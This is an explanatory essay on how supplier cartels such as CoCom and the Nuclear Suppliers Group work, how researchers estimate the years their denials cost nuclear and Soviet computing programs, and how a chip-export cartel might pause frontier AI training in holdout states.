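# How long supplier cartels have delayed outsiders' weapons and technology programs

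## What are supplier cartels, and how do they work?

A supplier cartel, or supplier regime, is a group of states that agree to withhold listed goods and know-how from certain buyers. Its aim is to stop those buyers from building things such as nuclear weapons, long-range missiles or fast computers, whereas an ordinary cartel restricts sales to keep prices up. Western governments set up the first large supplier cartel, CoCom, in 1949. Four later ones are still active: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods, and the Australia Group for chemical and biological items.

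Each cartel works from a control list of items that members have agreed to export only under license or not at all. Listing tanks causes little argument, but members disagree about dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools and computers. They disagree because refusing to export these items costs the seller's own industry money and hurts harmless customers as well as dangerous ones.

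Some buyers give up when they are refused, but determined states carry on, and a cartel can at most delay them. The length of the delay depends partly on how many other ways they have to get the goods, so it matters how the cartel works.

### Agreements without a treaty

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris on January 1, 1950. It targeted the Soviet Union, its allies in Eastern Europe, and Communist China. Seven states founded it (the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg), and by 1953 it had fifteen members, including West Germany and Japan. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubted that the members had ever put their agreement in writing. Members had no legal duty to take part or comply.

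CoCom kept a munitions list, an atomic energy list, and an industrial list for dual-use items, which was divided into grades. Members agreed not to sell the top grade without special permission, to sell the middle grade only in fixed quantities, and to monitor how buyers used the rest. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958. Decisions had to be unanimous. CoCom could not punish anyone, so national customs officers and courts enforced the controls.

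A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A state can make this material by enrichment or reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of the useful isotope in natural uranium. A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium for reactor fuel or bombs. Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both processes have civilian uses, so a buyer can always give a peaceful reason for wanting the technology.

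The Nuclear Suppliers Group was a response to India's nuclear explosion of May 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*, Kissinger, then US secretary of state, chose a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear states over a large public conference. The United States invited Britain, France, West Germany, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union. CoCom had targeted the Soviet bloc, but the new group included the Soviet Union and targeted any state without nuclear weapons that might try to build them.

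The group first produced a trigger list of specifically nuclear goods, which members would sell only if the buyer accepted inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Fifteen governments published the guidelines in February 1978. They promised "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, not a ban. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British archives to show that the arrangement was unfinished. France would not require buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear sites as a condition of sale, and after September 1977 the full group did not meet again until March 1991.

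The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a dual-use list only in 1992, after the discovery of a secret weapons program in Iraq. The group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* explains that the program had bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to build items on the trigger list. At its 1992 meeting, the group also adopted the all-sites inspection rule that France had resisted. The group works by consensus, its guidelines are non-binding, and each government applies them through its own export law.

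In 1987, after four years of secret talks, the Group of Seven industrial states announced a supplier cartel for missiles, the Missile Technology Control Regime. It now has 35 members, including Russia and, since 2016, India. China applied in 2004 and remains outside. Under the regime's central rule, members start from a strong presumption of denial when considering exports of any complete rocket or drone able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers, or of its main subsystems. The rule also covers civilian space launchers, since they use much the same technology. A second category of parts, materials and test equipment requires an export license, but members have more latitude to approve it. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) describes the guidelines as politically but not legally binding, with every export left to the "sole and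 sovereign judgement" of the exporting government. The regime has no secretariat, and the French foreign ministry circulates messages among members.

CoCom closed on March 31, 1994, with 17 members, because its Communist targets had largely ceased to exist. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from July 1996 and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. According to its own history, it had 33 founding members, including several former CoCom targets such as Russia. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) puts the membership at 42, not including China. Under its *Initial Elements* (1996), the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states".

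Wassenaar also lacks CoCom's veto. Selling an embargoed item under CoCom required every member's consent, so the strictest member usually got its way. In Wassenaar, each government decides its own exports, and no country can veto another's decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*. Members do still need consensus to change the control list, which gives the advantage to whichever member least wants a new control. In January 2024, the European Commission referred to reports that Russia had been blocking controls on emerging technologies in this way, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026).

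### From application to refusal

Suppose that in 1977 a French firm wanted to sell a Soviet ministry a computer that was on CoCom's embargo list. The firm applied to the French government for a license, but the government could not approve the sale on its own. If French officials supported the sale, they filed an exception request, which asked CoCom to allow that sale only, and the delegates considered it at their weekly meeting.

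The request then went to the other capitals. In Washington, a working group from the departments of State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury examined it, with advice from the CIA. The group looked at the machine's specifications, its stated use, its user, and whether the Soviet buyer could get the same thing outside CoCom. If the departments disagreed, the request went to more senior officials. CoCom's rules gave members 18 days to answer, plus two weeks if they had not answered by then, and the United States missed that deadline more often than any other member. A single objection was enough to block the request. If the French firm had bought the computer from America under license, it also needed a separate American permit to resell it.

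CoCom rarely refused requests outright. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that 31 of 1,087 requests were rejected in 1977, and that the United States objected in 30 of those cases. The number of rejections is a poor measure of how much CoCom restricted, because firms had little reason to file requests they expected to fail, and governments often kept difficult cases from the committee, either by settling them privately at a high level or by deciding that no request was necessary. A member could also defy a refusal by declaring a national interest, though a US official counted only about a dozen such cases in thirty years.

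Under Wassenaar, the exporting government alone decides whether to approve an export application. If it refuses, and the item is on the sensitive part of the list, it tells the other members within 60 days. The refusal doesn't bind them, so another member may sell the buyer an essentially identical item the following week, provided it notifies the rest within 60 days.

### Ways round a refusal

The simplest way around a cartel is to buy legally from a supplier outside it. Sweden and Switzerland never joined CoCom, and the Office of Technology Assessment recognized them as major alternative sources for some listed products, although both cooperated informally and avoided sales that might provoke a serious confrontation. Brockmann and colleagues count eight members of the missile regime among the 13 states that exported new complete missiles with a range above 280 kilometers between 1987 and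 2021, which leaves five outside it. When a government blocks a sale alone, the buyer can turn even to that government's allies. In July 1978 President Carter blocked the American firm Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency, and the contract eventually went to a French company.

A buyer can also seek goods that are not on the list. In 1976 British officials learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, which are ordinary industrial electrical equipment, for uranium enrichment. No agreed list covered inverters, and once the nuclear group stopped meeting there was no obvious forum for adding them. Britain had to ask each supplier country separately to impose its own control, and Stewart describes the results as slow and patchy.

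A buyer can get listed goods through a front company, a firm that exists to hide the real buyer. The licensing officer sees a plausible civilian customer in a harmless country, and the goods go on to the real buyer after delivery. Espionage can supply designs and know-how without a sale. The Soviet Union used both illegal diversion and spying on a large scale. Wallerstein and Snyder recount in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* that a double agent gave French intelligence the Soviet shopping list for 1979 to 1981, with a budget in rubles for each item.

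Technology can also leak through secondary suppliers, which are sellers outside the cartel that were often once denied it themselves. Pakistan, for example, became a source of enrichment technology for North Korea and Iran. Such leaks are particularly troublesome because each determined state that acquires the technology may then supply the next one.

Finally, a state can make the item at home. This is usually expensive, but it gives other countries the least to interfere with. A refusal to supply may even encourage home production. The Star describes Wassenaar as a humiliation in Chinese eyes and a driving force behind China's push for self-reliance in defense technology. States also combine these routes. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) finds that every state that sought the bomb used more than one.

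### Why members sell anyway

A cartel member that refuses a sale bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the security benefit. If a rival is likely to make the sale anyway, the member loses the money and gains nothing. Gheorghe, a political scientist, bases a general account of nuclear proliferation on this problem.

In that account, nuclear exporters mostly want market share, and a buyer can play several of them off against each other. Sellers compete on price, but also by offering more capable plants and looser conditions, so a supplier that insists on strict inspection loses contracts to one that does not. The number of possible bidding contests grows quickly with the number of suppliers. With ten suppliers, a buyer can choose four bidders in 210 ways. Even a buyer talking to a single seller benefits, because the seller knows the buyer could go elsewhere.

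India in the 1950s is her main example. Homi Bhabha, who ran its atomic program, told Western suppliers just enough about one another to keep them nervous. In 1951 one British official worried about "running a bad third to the French and the Americans". By 1955 Britain had given India the design for its first research reactor, which was better than the one France had offered and came on terms that gave India more control. That July, while the United States was arranging another reactor near Bombay, Bhabha accepted an invitation to Moscow, and Indian officials afterwards would neither confirm nor deny a Soviet deal. India also kept its imported plants free of international inspection.

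Gheorghe argues that only the great powers can stop this kind of auction, by forcing suppliers into a cartel with common rules. They can do this most easily when a single power dominates, and it gets harder with more great powers and fiercer competition among them. The dates when states acquired nuclear weapons fit this argument. Of the ten states that acquired them between 1945 and 2014, seven did so by 1974, when superpower rivalry was intense and no effective cartel existed. Two more did so between 1975 and 1990, and one after that.

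South Korea is an example of how a supplier cartel works. In the 1970s it wanted to buy a reprocessing plant from France and heavy-water reactors from Canada. The United States got France to withdraw in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless Seoul dropped the French deal. Washington also threatened to cut off funding for reactors it had already sold to South Korea. Seoul began to back down in January 1976, and by 1981 it had given up its effort to stay within reach of a bomb. But South Korea was an ally that relied on American protection, which gave Washington a lot of leverage. It is less clear what the same cartel could have done to a state with less to lose.

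Gheorghe calls the Nuclear Suppliers Group "highly effective" from the late Cold War on, while Stewart finds in the archival record that it did not meet for more than thirteen years and left dual-use goods off its list. They can both be right, because Gheorghe's trade data count whole facilities and not component parts. Sales of complete enrichment and reprocessing plants dried up, but Pakistan could still buy parts, and did. Gheorghe's comparison also covers only three periods, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, was also working to limit proliferation.

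At least at first, CoCom held together because American aid was worth more to Western Europe than trade with the East. In 1949 the aid came to almost $6.3 billion, while the region's entire trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion, and from 1951 US law provided for cutting off aid to any country that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Members still found CoCom useful, but a French official told the Office of Technology Assessment: "When the real interests of a country are concerned, CoCom doesn't matter." Companies also helped police the rules. French and German officials both remarked that, for purely commercial reasons, companies kept a close eye on competitors who might be evading them.

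If Gheorghe is right, cartels should weaken as the number of rival great powers grows. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that the Russia–Ukraine war continued to strain all the surviving regimes in 2025. They still made small updates to their lists.

### What a chip cartel would be

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, in nanometers. A smaller number means a newer node, which generally packs more computing into the same area of silicon.

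A chip-based pause would halt frontier AI training, the training of the most capable AI models, in states outside the agreement (the holdouts) by denying them advanced chips and the tools that make them. It would be another supplier cartel, with chips and chipmaking tools on its control list, and it would depend on chokepoints, which are inputs that very few suppliers make and buyers cannot easily replace. Parts of such a list already exist. With the Wassenaar Arrangement deadlocked, the European Union's member states agreed among themselves in 2025 to control chips above a set level of computing performance, and in April 2026 they accepted further commitments that extend to some chipmaking equipment, as the National Law Review reports. Those rules require exporters to get a license, whereas a pause would require every supplier to refuse sales to holdouts for as long as it lasted. Holdouts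 could try every method used to get around earlier cartels.

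## How can anyone tell how many years a denial cost?

Every estimate of how long a denial delayed a country's first bomb test compares the actual test date, which historians can usually find, with the date the country would have tested if suppliers had sold it everything it asked for. Historians can't look up the second date, and experts who disagree about the length of the delay mostly disagree about that date.

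### Gap and delay

A delay is how many more years a state took to reach a goal than it would have without the denial. This differs from a gap, which is how many years a state is behind the leader in a technology, whatever the cause.

Suppose the leading country builds a certain kind of computer in 1970, and a rival under embargo builds one ten years later. The rival's ministries spent much of that decade fighting over the project, and even with free access to foreign parts they would have taken until 1977 to finish. Mismanagement therefore accounts for seven of the ten years, and the denial accounts for three.

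The gap between two countries' technology is much easier to measure than the delay a denial caused, but it doesn't prove that controls worked. In 1986 the CIA estimated that the Soviet semiconductor industry was eight to nine years behind the American one. The US diplomat Darrow Godeski Merton reports in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* that the agency considered export controls only "possibly" a factor and put more of the blame on Soviet production and management. The CIA's estimate therefore gives almost no indication of how many of those years the controls caused.

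In real programs the causes also overlap, and the years don't add up as neatly as seven and three. Imagine that an embargo makes some machines arrive three years late, but the factory meant to house them is itself four years late. Selling the machines on time would have changed nothing, so the denial cost no time at all. If the same country had finished its factory on schedule, the same refusal would have cost it three years. Bad management can hide the effect of a denial, which means that a short delay in a badly run program is weak evidence about what would happen to a well-run one. (Then again, a well-run program may be quicker to find another supplier.)

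To estimate a delay, researchers need to know when the program began, when suppliers started refusing it, when it reached its goal, and what else slowed it down. Archives often contain the three dates. Assessing the other causes of delay takes judgment, and researchers have tried five ways to make that judgment less arbitrary.

### Asking the officials

Many estimates of these delays come from governments, such as the US estimate that denial delayed Pakistan's bomb by two years. Intelligence agencies may know which orders a supplier cancelled and which shipments never arrived. But when they publish an estimate without their reasoning, readers can't tell whether it is a careful count or a guess.

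Officials who run export controls also have an obvious reason to believe in them, and it shows in how they value a breach. In the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair of the 1980s, the Soviet Union got $17 million worth of Japanese machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Some in Washington put the damage at $30 billion, more than 1,700 times the price of the tools. Merton explains that this estimate rested mainly on the claim, which he calls hyperbolic, that the United States would have to replace its entire fleet of nuclear submarines.

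Not all officials lean this way. James Noren, a CIA economist, wrote in 2001 that the agency had been "consistently bearish" about the controls, because Washington often failed to get other countries to cooperate and the Soviet Union usually found substitutes within its own bloc. The CIA did not administer the controls, so it had less reason to defend them. It still could not say how much illicit Western technology had helped the Soviet Union, though many in Washington wanted an answer.

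Officials in the denied state are not neutral either, since they can blame an embargo for a late project or boast about beating one. Their actions may be more informative than their statements. Merton suggests that the strongest indirect evidence for the controls is how hard Moscow lobbied against them. This is reasonable evidence that the controls hurt, but they could have done so by raising the price of goods without delaying any program.

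### Planned dates and actual dates

Planners are optimistic, and large technical projects run late even in countries under no embargo. So if an embargoed program planned to finish in 1980 and finished in 1985, some or all of the five-year delay might have happened without the embargo.

Outside forecasts are an even worse baseline. The political scientist Jacques Hymans collects several in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, a study of why some bomb projects go faster than others. Thomas Schelling predicted in 1976 that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries would have little difficulty making nuclear bombs. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the US nuclear establishment, wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialized society with enough determination could do it in less than three years, and that a country such as Pakistan might need "a little longer".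 By Hymans's dating, Pakistan took 18 years. The gap of well over a decade is more likely due to an error in the forecast than to supplier denials, but anyone who used Reed and Stillman's number as the baseline would be tempted to credit suppliers with most of it.

Leaders also change their minds. The French prime minister Pierre Mendès France decided to pursue nuclear weapons in December 1954, and France tested a bomb in February 1960. In between, several of his successors tried to ignore the decision. The political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch argues that in nuclear programs generally, leaders repeatedly decide whether to speed up or turn back as resources and threats change. On that view, a program may miss a date only because a leader lost interest for a while.

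The method works better on a small scale. If a program's records show that a finished hall stood empty for 18 months while engineers waited for one refused component, 18 months is a fair first estimate of the delay the refusal caused. Records that detailed are rare, and states with secret weapons programs have little reason to release them.

### Programs that had help

Another approach is to find a similar program that suppliers did help and see how much faster it went. If help saves five years, refusing it should delay a program by about five, unless the state can get the same thing elsewhere.

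The best-known work on this is by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, who studied "sensitive" nuclear assistance, meaning help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design. He counted at least fourteen transfers between 1958 and 2002 and found that states that received such help were more likely to get the bomb. According to the think tank Carnegie's account of an event with Kroenig (Carnegie 2010), states are particularly worrisome suppliers because they have the resources and expertise to help and can undermine export controls.

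Other researchers have asked whether civilian help prompts states to seek nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that states with more agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation were more likely to start a weapons program, particularly when they faced security threats. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow later found something similar for International Atomic Energy Agency technical aid related to producing and handling nuclear fuel. But a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign up for civilian help, so in both studies the wish for a bomb may have come before the help. Researchers also cannot convert a higher chance of starting or finishing a program into a number of years.

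Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, doubts that help makes much difference even to states that get it. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages: diffusion, when a state gains access to the technology; adoption, when it puts the technology into production; integration, when it reorganizes its existing systems around the technology; and stabilization, when other states act to contain the effects. Export controls mostly affect diffusion. A state can get through that stage and still fail, because blueprints and machines usually arrive without tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot write down. The state may also lack the engineers, materials or competent government that the original owner took for granted.

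Montgomery even argues that help can slow a program down. He cites Scott Kemp's estimate that Pakistan's eventual centrifuge design, based on foreign plans, took six years to complete, against an average of two for simpler home-grown designs. He adds that the states that seek help are often the least able to use it. If only weak programs ask for help, helped programs will look slow even when the help was useful. The comparison could also be biased in Kroenig's favor if suppliers prefer to help programs that look likely to succeed.

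Goods that got through are also evidence, because a refusal can't delay a program by more time than the goods would have saved. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers. According to a 1975 survey that Merton cites, many of them stood unused years later, and 85 percent of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand on tracing paper. The economist Morris Bornstein concluded in 1985 that Western technology had brought only modest gains in Soviet productivity, because industry there struggled to absorb it. If so, refusing to sell the same goods would have caused little delay. But photocopiers in design offices are weak evidence about a military project with first call on the country's best engineers.

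### Before and after the controls changed

Comparing a country with its own past avoids the need to find a similar country that faced no embargo. Suppose an industry was falling behind the leader by a fifth of a year every year before an embargo, and by half a year every year after it. Over ten years of embargo, the gap grows by five years. Two of those would have come anyway, so the embargo added three.

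The calculation works only if the old trend would have continued and nothing else changed at the same time. But other conditions usually change when controls do. CoCom's early expansion of its embargo list, for example, coincided with the Korean War, when military budgets and priorities were also changing. Governments also tend to tighten controls in response to a program's progress. Montgomery notes that they strengthened nuclear export controls after discovering Iraq's clandestine program and the Khan network, the smuggling ring that sold Pakistan's enrichment technology. When suppliers react like this, the tightest controls fall on programs that were already doing well, which makes the controls look less effective than they were.

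A before-and-after comparison can also mislead if the controls slow the leader. In 1999 the United States introduced controls to keep satellite technology from China. The American share of the world market for commercial satellites fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. Merton blames the controls, which he says accidentally strengthened European competitors. That may be right, but some of the fall may have come before the controls, since his starting figure is from four years earlier. The share later recovered to about half, which he credits mainly to other policies. If controls do reduce sales for the leader's firms, those firms may have less to spend on research, and the leader may slow down too. The gap between the two countries could then stay the same, or even shrink, despite a real delay in the denied country.

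Despite these limits, the method is probably the best one for an industry with steady yearly data, such as chipmaking, where researchers can see the trend before the controls. It is much less useful for a program with a single goal, such as a first nuclear test, because there is no trend to compare.

### Comparing all the bomb projects

With enough programs to compare, statistics might separate the effect of denial from everything else, but there have been few nuclear weapons programs. Hymans finds 17 cases since 1942 in which a state decided to pursue the bomb, leaving out states that only explored the idea. He measures each program from that decision until the state first tested a weapon successfully, fielded untested weapons, or gave up.

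| | Begun 1942–1964 | Begun 1970–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 7 | 10 |
| Succeeded | 7 | 3 |
| Abandoned | 0 | 6 |
| Unresolved when Hymans wrote | 0 | 1 (Iran) |
| Years to success | United States 3, Soviet Union 4, Britain 6, France 6, China 9, India 10, Israel 15 | South Africa 5, Pakistan 18, North Korea 29 |

Hymans puts the average time to success at about seven years for the earlier group and about 17 for the later one. The slowdown surprised people who had expected the technology to get easier as it aged. It fits the history of supplier cartels fairly well, since the nuclear suppliers organized themselves between the periods when the two groups typically worked. If denial explained the whole difference, it would have delayed the later group by about ten years on average.

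The later average rests on three countries, so the comparison depends heavily on which ones are included. Excluding North Korea cuts the difference between the groups to about four years, while excluding only South Africa raises it to about 16. The totals also depend on definitions. Hymans treats North Korea's 2006 test as a failure and counts its 2009 test as the first success, which adds three years to its total. India's project was officially for a "peaceful nuclear explosive", and India already had ready access to separated fissile material when the project began. Hymans warns that all lists of past nuclear projects are quite unreliable, though he says the other available lists show the same trend.

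Averaging only the successes also leaves out most of the later projects. Six states gave up, after between six years (Syria) and 33 years (Libya), and Iran's project was still unfinished after 26 years. Some of these projects might eventually have succeeded, which would probably have raised the average. Others were abandoned for reasons unrelated to supply, so including them would make the average reflect politics more than export controls.

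Hymans attributes the slowdown to management. In his account, a bomb project needs large numbers of scientists and technicians who care about doing careful work, and it gets them when leaders respect their professional standards. In states with weak institutions, leaders tend to interfere and unintentionally wreck their own projects. He also considers technical difficulty, the leaders' determination, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, alliances, military threats and money, and thinks each helps explain the slowdown but none is enough. For instance, experience with nuclear technology ought to make a project faster, yet the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain finished quickly when the field was new, while most of the later states had been running research reactors for years before they started.

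His list doesn't include supplier controls as a separate factor, so his case against them is incomplete. His best counterexample is South Africa, which began in 1974 and took five years, so a project could start late and still finish quickly. But one fast project doesn't show that the others would have been just as slow with willing suppliers. Denial may also delay chaotic programs more, because they need to import things that a well-organized program could make for itself.

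Koch, in *Frustration and Delay* (2019), gives the supply side a larger role and treats delay as a secondary effect of the controls. This emphasis suits a study of determined states, since a policy can fail to prevent a bomb and still postpone it. The disagreement with Hymans is hard to settle from the dates alone, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the suppliers' guidelines both arrived in the 1970s, and by then the states trying for the bomb were mostly poorer or less industrialized than the first few. With so few cases, a statistical model is unlikely to separate the effects of these changes.

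The explanations predict different patterns of delay within a program. If denial is the main cause, delays should be concentrated in work that depends on imports, and they should shrink when the state finds a new supplier. If management is the main cause, a project should lose time even at stages that need nothing from abroad. Testing this takes detailed histories of individual programs, and cross-national data can only suggest which ones to study.

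### The states that never started

All these comparisons cover only programs that exist. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that looking only at such programs hides most of what outside pressure achieves. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions against would-be nuclear states a credible threat. Miller finds that since then sanctions have not stopped programs already under way but have deterred other states from starting them.

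The argument is that leaders consider how much sanctions would hurt before they pursue a bomb. A state that depends on the United States for trade and protection has a lot to lose, so it does not try to build one. A state with few such ties goes ahead, and Washington then imposes sanctions on the governments they hurt least. Anyone who counts only the sanctions imposed will therefore see mostly failures. This is a selection effect, in which the process that determines which cases we observe also determines how they turn out.

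Studying only the weapons programs that exist can greatly understate the effect of outside pressure. In a hypothetical case, ten states want a bomb. The threat of punishment deters six from trying, and outside pressure delays the other four by two years each. A researcher who studies only those four programs will report an average delay of two years, which is correct for them but omits the effect on the six states that never tried.

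Miller tested the argument using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of US sanctions episodes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Hymans's chart, which he made for another purpose, fits the argument fairly well. Six of the projects on it began in the 1970s, and only four began later, in North Korea, Iraq, Iran and Syria, none of which relied on American protection as South Korea did. But other things could also explain why fewer states started projects, including the treaty and the supplier controls themselves.

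Miller's evidence is about sanctions, which punish a state for having a program. A supplier cartel instead withholds what the program needs. Miller's results don't establish that the same reasoning applies to denial, but it probably does, because a leader who expects every supplier to refuse will also expect a longer and more expensive project.

The selection effect is a serious problem for judging nonproliferation policy as a whole, because it leaves out the states that were deterred. The surviving programs are still the right ones to study when asking how long denial delays a state that keeps going, but their delays shouldn't be used to estimate the effect on other states.

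### When refusal helps the other side

Denial can also push a state to try harder. In *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, Petrovics (2018) used more than 8,000 yearly observations of countries from 1945 to 2012 and concluded that the most common coercive tactics are more likely to encourage proliferation than to reverse it. In her analysis, a policy's effect depends mostly on how it changes the target's sense of its own security. A government that reads a refusal as a hostile act may decide that it needs the weapon after all. Her category of coercion covers more than export controls, so her finding suggests that denial can backfire but doesn't measure the effect of denial alone.

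Refusal may also lead a state to build up its own industry, and the measured delay then depends on when one measures it. Suppose an embargo makes a country three years late with its first home-built machine. By the second generation, its engineers have caught up on experience and it is only one year late. By the third, it makes machines it would otherwise have bought abroad, so suppliers have nothing left to refuse. Someone who measured only the delay to the first machine would judge the embargo a success, even though it eventually made the country harder to stop.

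Suppliers would also have some influence without an embargo. Montgomery points out that a country that sells a technology can make the buyer dependent on its supplies and discourage it from inventing its own. The seller can also watch what the buyer does with the goods, and may get opportunities for sabotage. A full account of a denial would weigh the years of delay gained against the loss of these advantages and the chance that putting an item on a control list shows everyone else that it is worth having.

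## Did CoCom keep the Soviet Union behind in computing?

CoCom restricted computer sales to the Soviet Union from 1950 until the country broke up in 1991, and by the 1980s Soviet computers were years behind American ones. American analysts who studied the gap at the time mostly blamed Soviet management. Export controls probably widened the gap, especially in mass production, but nobody has worked out by how many years.

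### How far behind were Soviet computers?

*Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a declassified CIA assessment, has the most detailed measurements. It pairs Soviet civilian products with American ones that did the same job and counts the years between their first deliveries. By this measure, the Soviet SM-4 minicomputer was four years behind the American PDP-11/34A that it copied.

| Technology | What it is | US lead in years |
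|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | Hold the data a computer is working on | 3 to 5 |
| Microprocessors | Fit a computer's processor onto one chip or a few | 4 to 6 |
| Minicomputers | Mid-sized machines for laboratories and factories | 4 to 6 |
| Mainframes | Large general-purpose machines | 7 to 8 |
| Large software systems | Programs that serve many users or respond at once | 5 to 10 |
| Supercomputers | The fastest machines, for heavy scientific calculation | at least 9 |
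| High-performance disks | Store large amounts of data for quick access | about 10 |
| Tape drives | Store data more slowly and cheaply | 18 |

The figure for supercomputers is a minimum because the Soviet Union did not yet have a supercomputer. An American company delivered the first commercial one, the Cray-1, in 1976, and the CIA did not expect a Soviet equivalent before 1985. Poor disks also held back Soviet machines that were otherwise quite fast. Western engineers thought that above about five million operations per second, a Soviet computer would spend so much time waiting for data that a better processor would help little.

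First deliveries are easy to date, but they make the Soviet industry look better than it was, because a factory that delivers one working machine counts as having caught up with one that delivers thousands. The CIA thought that accounting for volume and quality would add at least several years to the American lead. For mainframes it suggested adding about four years, which made the gap 11 or 12 years.

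The Soviet Union made far fewer microprocessors and minicomputers than companies outside the Communist world. Those companies shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected, on fragmentary evidence, that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or perhaps 60,000 to 600,000. By late 1981, customers around the world had installed nearly 100,000 of the PDP-11 minicomputers made by the American company DEC. In 1979 the Soviet Union hoped to be making 1,000 minicomputers a year in its main series by 1982.

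Low volume also makes it harder to improve production. American chipmakers told the CIA's analysts, or at least said publicly, that much of their progress came from making chips in very large numbers, because this quickly showed them which manufacturing steps were ruining the most chips.

Other estimates from the period are similar. In the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987), a panel of American scientists and engineers put the Soviet Union about 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technology and saw no sign that it was catching up. Merton reports a 1986 CIA estimate of eight to nine years for semiconductors. That is well above the three to five years for memory chips in the 1985 assessment, perhaps because it covers the whole industry rather than only the first deliveries of one product.

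In 1991, the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* still put the gap at 5 to 10 years or more in most key technologies. These estimates are less independent than they look, because the Academies' panels relied heavily on evidence from the same intelligence agencies. But Soviet experts do not seem to have been much more optimistic. Frantisek Janouch's *The Crisis in Soviet Computer Science* retells a Moscow joke in which Japanese experts assessing Soviet electronics tell their hosts that the country is behind "forever", rather than the 15 or 20 years they had assumed.

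### What the Soviet shopping lists show

The Soviet Union sought Western technology despite CoCom's refusals. In 1981 a KGB officer whom French intelligence called Farewell handed over documents on how the Soviet government chose, paid for and obtained it. The US government published much of this in a white paper in September 1985. On the day it came out, Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, mailed copies with a covering note, which the CIA has released as *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985).

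Soviet engineers at a design bureau working on a missile or a radar would ask for a Western machine or document. The Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons development, decided whether the request was worth pursuing, set a maximum price, and assigned it to the KGB, military intelligence, the trade ministry or another collector. The East European intelligence services helped. The commission had about half a billion rubles a year for this, or roughly $1.4 billion.

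One request, with a budget of 4.5 million rubles, was for an American machine that tested memory chips. The collectors got it, and Soviet engineers copied its design, which saved them several hundred person-years of work. They could also use the original to help copy Western chips.

Between 1976 and 1980 the program fully met more than 3,500 requests, bringing in over 30,000 pieces of hardware and over 400,000 technical documents. In the early 1980s it met about a third of its requests each year, while the number of requests grew by about 15 percent a year. The Gates white paper treats the unmet two-thirds as a sign that Western security and export controls were having some effect. That seems fair, although some of those requests may still have been pending.

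According to the National Academies, about 70 percent of the items acquired were subject to export controls. In the white paper, the figure covers only the acquisitions that Soviet officials considered most significant, 70 percent of which were "probably" controlled, embargoed or classified.

Either way, the 70 percent figure describes only the goods that got through and leaves out every failed attempt, so it does not measure how often controls failed. A program set up to get forbidden goods will obtain mostly forbidden goods, whether customs officers stop one shipment in ten or nine in ten. For the same reason, it proves little that the share was about the same in 1981–1985 as in the previous five years, when controls were looser. The Congressional Research Service (1982) describes a Reagan administration package of stronger export controls and more work against industrial espionage. The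 package's effect would show up in the number of failed attempts, which nobody counted.

The documents are also reports by officials to their superiors, and the Academies' panel warned that the officials might have exaggerated their success. Some of that success had little to do with CoCom, because many of the most valuable acquisitions came from spying on classified weapons work, which export controls are not designed to stop.

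### Smuggled computers

Richard Mueller, a West German smuggler, at one point had more than 75 firms in Western Europe and the United States, many of them front companies. Between 1978 and 1983 he used his firms to deliver to the Soviet Union advanced computers and chipmaking equipment worth many millions of dollars.

In late 1983 Mueller tried to deliver seven large DEC VAX computers to the Soviet Union, where engineers wanted them for designing chips. His front companies in South Africa and West Germany bought the machines in the United States. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment on its way east, but some of the equipment arrived. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Oskar Galeev and Girish Sastry also list the Bruchhausen semiconductor smuggling of 1977 to 1980 among the main CoCom evasions.

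Cases like these show that Soviet buyers could evade the controls, but only with effort. The National Academies' 1987 *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* cites intelligence estimates that the Soviet Union was paying at least twice the market price for illegal dual-use goods. It concludes that the controls raised costs and hindered Soviet buyers but rarely stopped them completely.

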